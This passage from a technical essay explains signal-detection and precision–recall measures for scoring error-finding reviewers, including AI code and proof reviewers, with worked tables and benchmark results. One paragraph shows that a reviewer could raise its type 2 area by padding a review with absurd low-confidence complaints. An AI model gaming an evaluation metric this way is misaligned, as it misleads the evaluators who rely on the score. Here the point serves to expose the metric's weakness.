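Meteorologists have tried making the cases countable instead. Glahn mentions one scheme that assumes a forecast every ten minutes while radar shows very tall storms, and another that divides the map into a grid and treats each hour separately. A scheme described by NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, counts every grid point once a minute and can use radar to limit which points count as correct non-warnings. Choosing among these schemes is like choosing whether to count paragraphs, sentences or words, and a fine grid brings back the trivial cases. Those cases can dominate the results, as *Finley Tornados*, a page by the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, shows with a famous set of forecasts from 1884. Of 2,803 forecasts, 2,680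 correctly predicted no tornado, and a forecaster who never predicted one would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Brooks and Correia say that the assumed share affects their results quantitatively but not qualitatively. That is plausible for large changes, but the assumed share can reverse the direction of smaller ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service at first warns of 70% of tornadoes and 75% of its warnings are false. Later it warns of 50% of tornadoes and 70% of its warnings are false.

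| Assumed share of tornadoes | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The service seems to get worse in the first two rows and better in the last.

Brooks's method applies only partly to reviewers. Brooks could check the assumed share against many years of warnings issued at different thresholds. A typical planted-error study has only one catch rate and one number of false claims for each reviewer, so it cannot check such an assumption. Brooks also followed one warning system over time, whereas a study of reviewers compares people or models that may divide the same document quite differently.

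We can compare d′ for two kinds of error without assuming a count of correct rejections. *Compared to What?* (Anderson-Frey and Brooks, 2021) reports that forecasters gave advance warning of 62.5% of weak tornadoes and 84.5% of strong ones. It gives no separate false-alarm figures, because a false alarm has no tornado whose strength could be rated. If both kinds of tornado share one false-alarm rate, it cancels when we subtract one d′ from the other, and d′ is 0.70 higher for strong tornadoes whatever the number of correct non-warnings. A study of reviewers can compare blatant and subtle planted errors in the same way, since a false claim matches no planted error of either kind. But this shows only which errors are easier for one reviewer to detect. Comparing two reviewers who make different numbers of false claims still requires the missing count.

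For that comparison, researchers can do as Brooks did and try a range of values for the proportion of units that contain errors. Brooks's range of 0.05 to 0.2 would give A and B's document between 80 and 380 error-free units, and A has the higher d′ throughout. But Brooks chose that range for tornadoes, and the proportion in a document could be lower. If the 20 planted errors were 1% of the things a reviewer might have questioned, there would be 1,980 error-free units, and B would have the higher d′.

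## Confidence ratings and the area under the ROC curve

If reviewers judge every unit, researchers don't have to guess how many units are error-free. If reviewers also rate how suspicious each unit seems, one reading of the document gives several points on the ROC curve. Researchers can then measure the slope that d′ assumes to be 1. They can also use these points to find the area under the curve, whereas A′ is based on a guess at the curve's shape from a single point.

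### From ratings to a curve

Suppose a proof has 120 steps, and 20 of them are flawed. A reviewer rates every step from 1 (certainly sound) to 5 (certainly wrong).

| Rating | Flawed steps | Sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 100 |

We can use the ratings to work out what this reviewer would have flagged at each threshold, starting with the strictest. Reporting only errors they were certain of, the reviewer would have flagged the steps rated 5, of which 8 were flawed and 2 were sound. With a slightly more lenient threshold, they would also have flagged the steps rated 4, for a total of 12 flawed steps and 8 sound ones. Each further row adds the next rating down.

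| Steps flagged | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 5 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 2/100 = 0.02 | 1.80 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 8/100 = 0.08 | 1.66 |
| Rated 3 to 5 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Rated 2 to 5 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 1.28 |
| All | 20/20 = 1 | 100/100 = 1 | |

The last row contains no information about the reviewer, because anyone who flags everything gets an H and an F of 1. Five ratings therefore give four useful points. Stanislaw and Todorov note that a scale with r ratings gives r − 1. All four points come from the same set of ratings, yet d′ is 1.80 at the strictest cut-off and 1.28 at the most lenient.

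The method treats ratings as thresholds. It assumes that if we had asked this reviewer to report only errors they were certain about, they would have flagged the ten steps they rated 5 and no others.

To find the area, we plot the points, add the bottom left corner (where the reviewer flags nothing), and join them with straight lines. The region under each line is a trapezoid, whose area is its width times its average height.

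| From F to F | Width | Average H | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.675 | 0.081 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.825 | 0.248 |
| 0.50 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 |

The total area is 0.84. More than half of it comes from the last trapezoid, where the reviewer would be flagging at least half of the sound steps. No editor would want a review with that many false alarms, so the area depends heavily on a part of the curve that hardly matters in practice. Two reviewers can have the same area even if one is much better at low false-alarm rates.

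### Why the area is also a percentage correct

The area equals the chance of picking the flawed item from a pair with one flawed and one sound item. We can check this with the proof ratings, where the 20 flawed and 100 sound steps make 2,000 pairs. If the reviewer always picks the step with the higher rating, the choice is right in 1,542 pairs and wrong in 192. The other 266 pairs are ties, and guessing would get half of them right on average. The expected score is (1,542 + 133)/2,000, or 83.75%, which is exactly the trapezoid area before rounding.

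We can see why the two numbers match by using one sound step's evidence as the threshold. The chance that a random flawed step has stronger evidence is the catch rate at that threshold, which is the height of the ROC curve. The share of sound steps with stronger evidence is the false-alarm rate, which is the position along the horizontal axis. Across all sound steps, this position moves evenly from 0 to 1, so the average chance of choosing correctly is the average height of the curve. The plot is one unit wide, so this average height equals the area under the curve.

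Stanislaw and Todorov trace this result to two works that the psychologist David Green wrote with colleagues in 1966. The result holds for people who don't favour either position in the pair. Someone who tends to choose the first step regardless of the evidence will score lower than the area.

### Trapezoids, normal curves and d-sub-a

The trapezoid method usually underestimates the area, because the true curve bulges above the straight lines between the points. The size of the error depends on where the points are. For example, two reviewers using a four-point scale might share the ROC curve from the earlier example of errors that vary in difficulty, which has a true area of 0.83. One spreads the three cut-offs widely, at 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the average evidence for sound material, and gets a trapezoid area of 0.81. The other is stricter, with cut-offs at 1, 1.5 and 2, and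 gets 0.77. The trapezoid method does not assume normal distributions, but its result still changes with the threshold, as Levi and colleagues point out.

A common remedy is to assume that the evidence is normal and fit a smooth curve. On z axes the curve is a straight line, so we convert each H and F to z values and find the line that fits best. For the proof reviewer this is

z(H) = 1.29 + 0.75 × z(F)

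The normal-model area then comes from the line's intercept and slope:

area = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²)) = Φ(1.29/1.25) = 0.85

The earlier formula for a normal-model area, Φ(d′/√2), is the special case with a slope of 1. Stanislaw and Todorov show that predicting z(H) from z(F) gives a different fitted line from predicting z(F) from z(H), and that a compromise line lies between them.

The slope also allows us to calculate d-sub-a, written d_a:

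d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

where s is the slope. Like d′, d_a is the distance between the average evidence for errors and for sound material. Its unit is the root mean square of the two standard deviations, a kind of average, because there is no longer one standard deviation for both. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d′.

The threshold cancels out of z(H) − s × z(F). Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for sound material, and a mean of m and a standard deviation of 1/s for errors. With the threshold at t, z(F) is −t and z(H) is s(m − t), so z(H) − s × z(F) is sm. For the proof reviewer, d_a is 1.45, 1.48, 1.48 and 1.45 at the four cut-offs, while d′ ranges from 1.80 to 1.28.

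The normal-model area and d_a contain the same information and always rank reviewers in the same order, since d_a = √2 × z(normal-model area). The area is easier to explain to an editor, but d_a spreads out scores near the top of the scale, where areas bunch together just below 1.

### Scores from language models

Researchers can often read graded evidence directly from a language model instead of asking for ratings. *Represented but misread*, the study in which models judged whether texts came from an AI, took the log-probability that a model gave to the answer "AI" and subtracted the log-probability of the answer "human". This gives every text its own score, so the curve has many points and the straight lines between them lose very little area. The study then converted the area to the scale of d′:

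d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

This is the equal-variance formula for the area, inverted. When the spreads are unequal, the result is d_a, though it is labelled d′ in the study. An area of 1 would give an infinite score, so the score has a ceiling that depends on the number of texts. With 100 pairs of statements, the ceiling is 3.64.

A pilot test in the same paper shows that confidence ratings can distinguish between models that all look nearly useless by catch rate alone. Four commercial models judged whether German chat messages were AI-written and rated their confidence. None of them caught more than 16% of the AI-written messages with any of five prompts. The confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 still ranked the messages fairly well, with areas between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt. An area of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81. That model's main problem was a very strict threshold, which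 a developer could lower. GPT-5.4-mini had areas between 0.20 and 0.34. An area below 0.5 means that a model tends to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, and moving the threshold can't correct that.

### A test of the indices on 960 people

Testing whether the threshold affects an index requires two conditions in which people are equally sensitive but have different thresholds. Levi and colleagues created these conditions in a 2024 memory experiment. Participants studied a list of words, then saw 126 words, half of them from the list, and rated from 1 to 6 how sure they were that each word was old. Everyone did this twice with different words. In the instructions before one test, the researchers implied that less than half of the words were old and asked for about 30% "old" answers. Before the other, they implied that more than half were old and asked for about 70%. Reminders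 during the test showed participants how they were doing.

Participants called 41% of the words old in one condition and 60% in the other, so the instructions worked, though less strongly than intended. The average ROC curves for the two conditions overlapped, which suggests that memory was equally good in both. The average slope was 0.80, the same as in earlier memory research.

Levi and colleagues then divided their 960 participants at random into many smaller "experiments" and tested each for a difference between the two conditions. They repeated this 5,000 times for each experiment size. At the usual significance level, a sound index should show a difference in about 5% of experiments.

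| Participants per experiment | d_a | d′ | A′ | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.7% | 12.8% | 12.1% | 100% |
| 48 | 6.1% | 23.7% | 21.9% | 100% |
| 96 | 8.9% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 100% |
| 192 | 14.6% | 79.0% | 75.7% | 100% |

The catch rate showed a false difference in every experiment, because the instructions changed how often people said "old". d′ and A′ were much better with 24 participants, but with 192 they showed a false difference in more than three quarters of the experiments. H − F, which always leads to the same conclusion as balanced accuracy, was slightly worse than either, at 85.5% of experiments.

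The experiment followed up simulations that Rotello and colleagues published in 2008, which compared conditions that differed only in threshold, using the percentage of correct answers, d′, A′ and two versions of a correlation called gamma. False differences were common unless an index's assumptions matched the simulated evidence. The simulations by Levi and colleagues described earlier repeated much of this work, partly because other researchers had given it so little attention. In the experiment, the rates of false differences for d′ and A′ stayed below the 100% that some simulations reached, because real answers are noisier. Real participants saw different words each time, whereas the simulations used the same evidence in both conditions.

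Even d_a gave false differences in 14.6% of the largest experiments, nearly three times the intended rate. Levi and colleagues attribute this to error in the slope, which they estimated for each person from at most five points. The estimate is close to the true ratio of the spreads but rarely equal to it, so d_a still changes slightly with the threshold, by an amount that only large experiments can detect. They suggest using a stricter significance level in large studies, such as 2.5% with about 100 participants. More trials per person should also make the slope estimate more precise, which would help d_a but not d′.

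Another explanation is possible. All the experiments drew on the same 960 people, so if their memory happened to be slightly better in one condition, larger experiments would detect that real difference more often. But d_a's rate rose in a similar way in simulations with many participants and few trials, where sensitivity was set to be equal, which supports the researchers' account.

Levi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how well d_a detects real differences, and an index can avoid false differences by being too imprecise to show any. The index also requires people to use enough of the rating scale to estimate a slope. The researchers excluded 269 of the experiment's 1,485 participants for using too few ratings, more than they excluded for inattention or near-chance scores. Some reviewers may be just as reluctant to use the middle of a scale. A study with 20 planted errors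 would also estimate the slope much less precisely than one with 63 old words per condition.

### Tim and John

d′ and A′ were wrong in the memory experiment because they implied a difference where there was none. They can also pick the wrong person. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, illustrate this with two invented people, Tim and John, who each see 1,000 objects and later have to tell them from 1,000 new ones. The first two rows of the table give their results.

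| | Hits | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | A′ | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim | 900 | 500 | 70% | 0.81 | 1.28 |
| John | 800 | 150 | 82.5% | 0.89 | 1.88 |
| Tim, with a stricter threshold | 850 | 100 | 87.5% | 0.93 | 2.32 |

Tim has the better memory, even though John does better on every index that uses a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. The third row shows that if Tim calls an object old only when the memory is fairly strong, Tim recognises more of the old objects than John and wrongly accepts fewer of the new ones. Tim's whole ROC curve lies above John's.

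According to Brady and colleagues, comparing two people always means asking who would have more hits if both had the same number of false alarms. Each index relies on an assumed shape for the ROC curve to estimate this. None of the assumed shapes is right for Tim, because half of the new objects feel at least slightly familiar to him but very few feel strongly familiar. When he becomes stricter, he makes 400 fewer false alarms and loses only 50 hits.

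Assuming a slope from other studies wouldn't have helped. With a slope of 0.8, d_a is about 1.4 for Tim and 1.8 for John, and even with a slope of 0.5, John's is still higher, at 1.7 to Tim's 1.6. The slope between Tim's two thresholds is only 0.19, far below nearly all the slopes in Swets's collection of ROC curves. Brady and colleagues based the numbers on a real memory task, so the example is plausible, but such a large reversal is probably uncommon. They recommend that researchers who ask about one item at a time collect ratings and plot the curve.

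### When reviewers rate only their own claims

In a free review, many AI reviewers could easily attach a confidence level to each comment, and an experimenter could then cumulate the ratings and compute an area as before. But because the reviewer has rated only the passages they criticised, the curve compares true claims with false claims rather than flawed passages with sound ones.

Suppose that Reviewers X and Y read a document with 20 planted errors and mark each of their claims as "sure" or "unsure".

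| | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| False claims | 4 | 4 |
| True claims marked "sure" | 4 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| False claims marked "sure" | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Area under the curve | 1.0 | 0.5 |

X's ratings separate true claims from false ones perfectly, which gives an area of 1, while Y's are no better than chance and give 0.5. But Y caught four times as many errors with the same number of false claims, so Y scores higher on d′, A′ and F1 however many sound units the document has. The 16 errors that X missed don't lower X's area, because X wrote no claims about them to rate.

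The area is still useful because it measures whether reviewers know which of their own claims are right. An editor with time to check only four comments would find four real errors by choosing the ones that X marked "sure". Y's ratings wouldn't help the editor choose, so four comments from Y's review would contain about three real errors on average. But an editor with time to check everything would learn far more from Y's review.

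### Type 1 and type 2

Psychologists who study metacognition, people's knowledge of their own knowledge, call the two tasks type 1 and type 2. The type 1 task is to judge the world, for instance whether a step in a proof is flawed. The type 2 task is to judge one's own answers, by being more confident in the right ones than in the wrong ones. Each task has its own ROC curve. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* defines a type 2 hit as a correct answer given with high confidence, and a type 2 false alarm as an incorrect one given with high confidence. The area for Reviewers X and Y is a type 2 area, calculated only from the cases where they answered "error".

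If reviewers answer "error" or "no error" for every unit and rate their confidence, researchers can calculate both the type 1 and type 2 areas. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models that judge whether they had perceived something or only imagined it. For the type 1 area, it gives each confidence rating a plus sign if the answer was "imagined" and a minus sign if it was "perceived", which puts both answers on one scale. For the type 2 area, it drops the signs and compares the ratings of correct and incorrect answers. In error finding, a confident "no error" would likewise go at the bottom of the type 1 scale and a confident "error" at the top.

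An "AUC" reported for an AI reviewer may be the area under either the type 1 or the type 2 curve. Cacioli's slopes for language models, for example, came from type 2 curves, which compared a model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones.

### How the type 2 area depends on the threshold

Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, give formulas for type 2 rates among "yes" answers alone, which is the situation in a free review. In the notation used here, suppose that a reviewer makes a claim when the evidence exceeds c and marks it "sure" when the evidence also exceeds a higher cut-off, k. Then

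share of true claims marked "sure" = Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of false claims marked "sure" = Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2 − c)

In each formula, the numerator is the catch rate or false-alarm rate the reviewer would have had with k as the threshold, and the denominator is the actual rate. The type 2 curve is therefore the part of the type 1 curve to the left of the reviewer's point, stretched to fill the whole plot. X's part stops at a catch rate of 20% and Y's at 80%, but both are stretched to the same size.

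Because of this stretching, the type 2 area changes with the threshold for making a claim. The next table shows the effect for a reviewer whose d′ is always 2 and whose confidence perfectly reflects the evidence. The type 1 area is 0.92 in every row.

| Threshold (c) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Type 2 area for written claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 50% | 0.87 |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.80 |
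| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.73 |

A stricter reviewer gets a lower area because it leaves out its weakest claims, which are the easiest to recognise as doubtful. A researcher comparing a cautious AI reviewer with a talkative one could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the talkative one was better at judging which of its claims were likely to be wrong.

Reviewers could also exploit this. Suppose a reviewer makes 6 true and 4 false claims and has a type 2 area of 0.75. If the reviewer adds 20 absurd complaints, all rated at the lowest possible confidence, the area rises to 0.96. The ratings now separate true claims from false ones much better, even though the review is much worse.

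According to *The future of metacognition research*, the type 2 area doesn't depend on whether people generally give high or low confidence ratings, but it does change with how well they perform the type 1 task. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* says that a good measure should be unaffected by task performance, by the threshold for answering "yes", and by the general level of confidence. The type 2 area meets only the last of these conditions.

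An alternative called meta-d′ is meant to meet all three. It is the d′ that would have produced the observed confidence ratings if the person had based them on all the evidence behind their answers. Researchers often divide it by the actual d′, and *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) calls this ratio metacognitive efficiency. A ratio below 1 means the person used less of the evidence when rating their confidence than when answering. In the analysis by Barrett and colleagues, meta-d′ stayed constant when a simulated person changed thresholds, provided the answers and confidence ratings were based on the same evidence.

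Meta-d′ doesn't solve the problem for free reviews, however. Its calculation starts from the threshold relative to d′, which is

−z(F) / (z(H) − z(F))

and F again requires the number of error-free units. Even if a researcher agreed on a count, F would often be too small. Barrett and colleagues recommend using meta-d′ only when all the rates involved, including the H and F that the ratings imply, lie between 0.05 and 0.95. Reviewer A, who made 6 false claims, has an F below 0.05 in any document with more than 120 error-free units.

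Cacioli had a similar difficulty with language models that answered factual questions. When a model always gives an answer, no trial has "nothing there" as the right response, so there is no separate type 1 d′ to divide by. Applying the formula anyway gives a ratio close to 1, however well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The remaining differences between models closely followed the slopes of their curves, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Cacioli therefore reported the type 2 curves instead of the ratio.

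### Using rated claims to compare A and B

Confidence ratings on written claims can still help experimenters compare two reviewers of the same document, as long as they don't reduce the ratings to a type 2 area. The stretching hides the catch rate, but experimenters can recover it because they know how many errors they planted. They can't recover the false-alarm rate, but they can compare the numbers of false claims instead, as in the earlier comparison with Reviewer C, because both reviewers read the same document.

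Reviewer A caught 12 errors with 6 false claims, and Reviewer B caught 16 with 24. Suppose that B had also rated each claim.

| B's claims | Planted errors caught | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 9 | 2 |
| Certain or probable | 13 | 6 |
| All | 16 | 24 |

If B had left out the claims rated only possible, B would have made 6 false claims, the same number as A, and caught 13 errors to A's 12. A lead of one error could be chance, but the comparison no longer depends on whether the document has 100 error-free units or 2,000. If B's certain and probable claims had included only 7 of the planted errors, A would have been clearly better at that level of caution. In either case, B's type 2 area wouldn't show which reviewer was better, because it contains no information about how many errors A caught.

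## Precision, recall and F1

Precision, recall and F1 use only the three counts used to compare A with B's more confident claims: planted errors caught, planted errors missed, and false claims. They leave out correct rejections, which nobody can count in a free review. This is a large part of why studies of AI reviewers report these measures so often.

### Scores from three counts

Recall is another name for the catch rate. Precision is the share of a reviewer's claims that are correct:

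precision = catches / (catches + false claims)

Reviewer A made 18 claims, of which 12 were correct, so A's precision is 0.67. Reviewer B made 40 claims, of which 16 were correct, so B's precision is 0.40. These figures stay the same whether the document has 40 sound paragraphs or 2,000 sound phrases.

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) criticizes F1 and related measures for ignoring true negatives, among other flaws. But sometimes a researcher wants to ignore them. *F* (2020), a paper on interpreting these scores, gives the examples of search engines, which leave countless irrelevant documents unretrieved, and fraud detection, where the number of legitimate transactions that nobody flags may be huge. Free review is similar, because reviewers make a few claims and leave a great deal of text without comment.

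Each measure is easy to maximise alone. Flagging everything gives perfect recall, and reporting only one blatant error gives perfect precision. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If each correct claim catches one planted error, this simplifies to

F1 = 2 × catches / (planted errors + claims)

A's F1 is 24/(20 + 18) = 0.63 and B's is 32/(20 + 40) = 0.53.

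The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A reviewer who flagged all 220 units in the document, 20 flawed and 200 sound, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.09. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.17.

F1 always ranks reviewers in the same order as the critical success index, which meteorologists use to score tornado warnings, because that index equals F1/(2 − F1).

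### F-beta and the cost of a miss

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. F-beta, written Fβ, lets a researcher choose the weights:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × catches / (β² × planted errors + claims)

When β is 0, this is precision, and as β grows it approaches recall. F2 favours catches, and F0.5 favours precision.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
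| F2 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Reviewer A has the higher F1 and reviewer B has the higher F2, from the same two reviews. They tie when β is about 1.55, according to a formula in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025). The ranking depends on how much the reader minds misses compared with false claims, so a study that reports one of these scores should state that preference and, ideally, the β at which its ranking would change.

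It is tempting to read β² as a price, so that F2 treats one miss as being as bad as four false claims. That isn't quite right. Fβ ranks reviewers by

(β² × misses + false claims) / catches

with lower values better. With a β of 2, A's 8 misses and 6 false claims cost 38 in total, and B's 4 misses and 24 false claims cost 40. An editor who really thought a miss was four times as bad as a false claim would therefore choose A. F2 favours B because it divides B's slightly larger total by 16 catches instead of 12. If the costs are known, it's simpler to add them up.

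Piérard and colleagues looked for a compromise between precision and recall that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. They rank the same systems by each measure, count the swaps of neighbouring systems needed to turn one ranking into the other, and choose the β whose ranking is halfway. For 16 entries in a medical imaging contest, that β was 0.43. Any β above about 1.5 gave the same ranking as recall, so precision would have had no effect on an F2 ranking. Their method finds the midpoint between two rankings, which may not be what an editor wants. It also can't help with A and B, because there is no ranking halfway between "A first" and "B first".

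### Why F1 is not a measure of sensitivity

F1 changes with the threshold. The next table shows Reviewer A's expected results at different thresholds, assuming 200 sound units, the equal-variance model and a constant d′ of 2.13.

| Threshold (c) | Catches | False claims | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1 | 28.6 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.81 (A's own) | 12 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
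| 1 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

F1 is low for both very lenient and very strict reviewers. A's threshold is close to the one that maximizes F1, while B's is much more lenient. Under the same model, B could raise F1 from 0.53 to 0.60 just by becoming stricter, so about two thirds of A's lead on F1 comes from the choice of threshold. CriticGPT's length bonus, which traded coverage against spurious claims, could shift F1 in the same way.

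F1 also changes with the number of errors the experimenter plants. Suppose A always catches 60% of errors and flags 3% of sound units, B always catches 80% and flags 12%, and the document always has 200 sound units.

| Planted errors | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
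| 100 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Cutting the planted errors from 20 to 5 lowers A's F1 from 0.63 to 0.43, although A's d′ hasn't changed. A still makes 6 false claims, since those come from the sound units, but now has only 3 catches. The number of planted errors also affects the ranking, and B has the higher F1 when there are more than 48.

Piérard and colleagues explain this on the ROC plot. All the points with the same Fβ lie on a straight line, and the lines for different scores fan out from one point on the horizontal axis, to the left of the plot. The distance from that point to the bottom left corner is

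β² × flawed units / sound units

When errors are rare, the lines fan out from a point almost exactly at the corner, and Fβ ranks reviewers in nearly the same order as precision does. When errors are common, that point is far from the corner, the lines are nearly horizontal, and the ranking is close to that of recall. Fβ therefore favours cautious reviewers if the experimenter plants few errors, and reviewers who complain readily if the experimenter plants many.

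Precision and F1 depend on how many errors there are to find, so it is risky to compare F1 between studies or to expect the precision from a test to carry over to ordinary work. A paper with ten planted errors probably contains more errors than most papers an editor receives, and the same reviewer would have lower precision on those ordinary papers.

There is a version of F1 that doesn't depend on the number of planted errors. It gives the F1 that a reviewer would have if flawed and sound units were equally common:

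2H / (H + F + 1)

But this contains F, the false-alarm rate, so it needs the count of sound units that F1 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Precision–recall curves and average precision

If reviewers rate their confidence in each claim, researchers can calculate precision and recall at several cut-offs and plot one against the other. The points for B come from the ratings in the previous section.

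| B's claims | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Certain or probable | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

B's F1 is 0.67 without the weakest claims, higher than A's 0.63. On the complete reviews, A ranks above B.

Average precision summarises the whole curve in one number. Starting with the most confident claims, it multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that cut-off, and adds up the results. For B this is

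0.45 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.57

Average precision counts the four errors that B never reported as zeros, which lowers B's score. This is an advantage over the type 2 area, which was higher for Reviewer X, who caught 4 errors, than for Reviewer Y, who caught 16. Average precision is 0.20 for X and 0.64 for Y, so it ranks the more useful reviewer higher.

Average precision still depends on how common errors are. The reviewer who rated 120 steps of a proof, 20 of them flawed, has an average precision of 0.56. With only 5 flawed steps and the same catch rate and false-alarm rate at every cut-off, it would be 0.30. The ROC area would be 0.84 in both cases. A guesser's average precision also changes, because it is roughly the share of steps that are flawed, which is 0.17 with 20 flawed steps and 0.05 with 5. A guesser's ROC area is always 0.5.

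### The other F1

Some benchmarks use the name "F1" for a different calculation. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, written by language models. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each flawed solution, and a model under test has to find that step or conclude that the whole solution is correct. The "F1" is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. These are the catch rate and the correct-rejection rate, except that a catch counts only if the model names the right step. The calculation does not use precision.

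The two scores can differ enormously. ProcessBench has 2,221 flawed solutions and 1,179 correct ones. The next table compares the scores for the whole collection, assuming that every reviewer who catches an error also names the right step. (The benchmark itself reports four subsets separately.)

| Reviewer | Ordinary F1 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every solution | 0.79 | 0 |
| Flags no solution | 0 | 0 |
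| Catches 60%, flags 3% of correct solutions | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Catches 80%, flags 12% of correct solutions | 0.86 | 0.84 |

A reviewer who marks every solution as flawed gets a higher ordinary F1 than a careful reviewer with A's rates, because nearly two thirds of the solutions are flawed. Marking everything as flawed would score from 0.68 on the grade-school problems to 0.86 on the subset with the most flawed solutions. ProcessBench's version of F1 gives this reviewer 0, because the reviewer gets every correct solution wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose this version to balance being overly critical against failing to notice errors.

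ProcessBench can use this score because every solution gets a verdict, so correct rejections can be counted, unlike in a free review. The score doesn't depend on the proportion of flawed solutions, but it still depends on the threshold. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, it falls from 0.84 at a neutral threshold to 0.66 when c is 1 or −1.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of F1 to compare a model that checks its own reasoning with seven separate checkers. The separate checkers give each step a continuous score, so the researchers tried about 200 thresholds for each checker on each dataset and kept the best. The new model, which gives only a yes or no, averaged an F1 of 67.4%, compared with 65.9% for the best separate checker. This method gives the separate checkers an advantage they wouldn't have in practice, so a badly placed threshold can't explain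 their lower scores.

Ordinary F1 depends on which outcome counts as positive. After its first stage of training, Xu and colleagues' model accepted 98.8% of correct final answers but rejected only 11.4% of wrong ones. Its ProcessBench-style F1 averaged 20%. About 27% of the answers were wrong, so an ordinary F1 for detecting correct answers would be about 85%.

Papers don't always distinguish between these scores. *MPBench* (2025), another test of step checking, describes ProcessBench's metric as a "negative F1 score", which would normally mean an ordinary F1 for detecting incorrect steps. Comparing two figures called F1 therefore requires checking their formulas first.

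### Rankings of AI code reviewers

Recent tests of AI code reviewers show how much the choice between these measures matters. In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested their own reviewing tool against two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The test set has 200 proposed code changes and 1,505 review comments that engineers had verified. A language model judged whether each comment from the tools raised the same concern, in the same place, as one of the verified comments.

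| Tool and model | Comments | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 301 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 435 | 7.2% | 28.9% | 11.6% |
| OpenCodeReview, GPT-5.5 | 728 | 234 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 21.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 266 | 74 | 27.8% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

In the first pair, Claude Code found 134 more of the listed issues than OpenCodeReview but wrote nearly seven times as many comments. OpenCodeReview's F1 is more than twice as high, and its Fβ would stay higher unless β were above about 2.6. Part of the difference comes from a deliberate filter. After the reviewing agents finish, OpenCodeReview uses a model to delete any comment that the code change contradicts. Because the filter can only remove comments, it can raise precision but not recall.

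In the second pair, OpenCodeReview has higher precision and higher recall than Codex, although it also made more unmatched comments (494 to 192). If its comments were deleted at random until 192 unmatched ones were left, about 91 matched ones would remain, still more than Codex's 74. More generally, if one of two reviewers of the same documents has both higher precision and higher recall, deleting its claims at random until it has no more false claims than the other would still leave it with more errors caught. It therefore also has the higher d′, however many sound units there are, provided that both reviewers do better than chance. This argument can't rank reviewers A and B, because A has higher precision but B has higher recall.

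*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measures precision and recall from programmers' edits instead of a list of known errors. It uses more than 500,000 code changes on GitHub that AI tools had reviewed, and a language model compares the tools' suggestions with the programmers' later edits. Precision is the share of suggestions that the programmer acted on. Recall is the share of issues that the tool had raised, out of all those fixed after the review. Both are averages over code changes, so a review with one suggestion counts as much as a review with twenty.

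The ranking of the tools depends heavily on β. These are four of the 11 tools in one comparison:

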